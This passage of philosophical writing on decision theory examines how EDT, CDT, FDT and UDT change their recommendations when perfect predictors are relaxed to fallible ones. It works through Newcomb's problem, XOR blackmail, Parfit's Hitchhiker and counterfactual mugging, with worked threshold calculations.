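Another reader thought one kind of relaxation was enough. He defined the perfect case as the limit as accuracy approaches 100%, and concluded that its answer must be the same as for every accuracy above the threshold. This is true for EDT when the box is opaque, but not in general, because a theory's advice can change abruptly at the limit, as EDT's does when the boxes are transparent.

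Sometimes the relaxation is easy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor in XOR blackmail, the case of the termites and the letter, and call it "a trivial exercise" to substitute a fallible one. Suppose Eve, who follows EDT, initially gives termites an even chance, and the predictor is right with probability R whether she pays or not. Once she has the letter, the probability of termites is 1 − R if she pays and R if she refuses. Paying is better by EDT's reckoning when

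$1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 < R × $1,000,000,

which means when R is above 0.5005. EDT's willingness to pay therefore doesn't depend on perfection.

A change in a theory's advice as a case gradually changes is not necessarily a flaw. EDT assigns the two acts equal value at an accuracy of exactly 0.5005, so little is at stake when its advice switches there. A large jump in value after a tiny change in the case would be more worrying. MacAskill argues that FDT has this problem, because a physical process could become more like a predictor in small steps, and at one of them FDT would switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. Demski answered that every theory has points where its advice switches, including CDT when someone is unsure about the causal structure. If an FDT agent can be similarly unsure whether a process counts as a predictor, her valuations can change gradually.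 But MacAskill also thinks there may be no fact about whether the process counts as a predictor, and so nothing for her to be unsure about.

In the standard Newcomb problem, EDT still recommends one box and CDT both if Omega's accuracy falls slightly below 1 for each act. If only Omega's overall record stays close to perfect, EDT's recommendation can reverse, as it did with the predictor that read Alice's disposition but missed her slips. Relaxing the case in this second way is reasonable if the case specifies only that Omega is always right, but not if it specifies Omega's accuracy given each act. The recommendations also depend on how Omega works. If it sorts people into types, EDT still recommends one box as long as Alice doesn't know too much about her own type, and CDT still recommends both. If Omega simulates her, Neal argues that CDT recommends one box, because she may be the simulation.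 Anyone who objects to CDT because it leaves people poor in the perfect case therefore first has to explain how Omega makes its predictions.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, suppose that the driver is right with probability R about both payers and refusers, and that the traveller values his life at $1,000,000. A policy of paying is then worth R × $999,000 and a policy of refusing (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so paying is better when R is above about 0.50025. Above that threshold, followers of UDT and FDT still pay, while followers of CDT still refuse once in town. Followers of EDT pay only when the driver is perfect, so the perfect case makes EDT look better than it is. The driver could also be fallible because she reads only present intentions, and be nearly always right because few travellers change their minds. A traveller who sincerely intends to pay and later changes his mind would then get his lift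 for nothing, so the argument for paying holds only if the driver is also good at predicting changes of mind.

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, one can relax either Omega's perfection or the impossibility of an odd digit when the digit is even. Relaxing Omega's perfection makes little difference, since if odd and even are equally likely, paying is the better policy whenever Omega's accuracy is above 0.505. Replacing the digit with a coin makes both results possible, and UDT then recommends paying, because the policy can be judged from a definite time before the toss. But one could instead keep the digit and give Alice a one in a thousand doubt about her proof that it is even. Paying is then worth $4,950 by her probabilities before the proof, but 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, or −$89.90, by her probabilities after it. The story doesn't specify which probabilities she should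 use, so the verdict in favour of paying fails the test until someone specifies the prior. Demski himself says in his replies to MacAskill that expected utility according to the prior "becomes an unclear notion" when the uncertainty is about logic.
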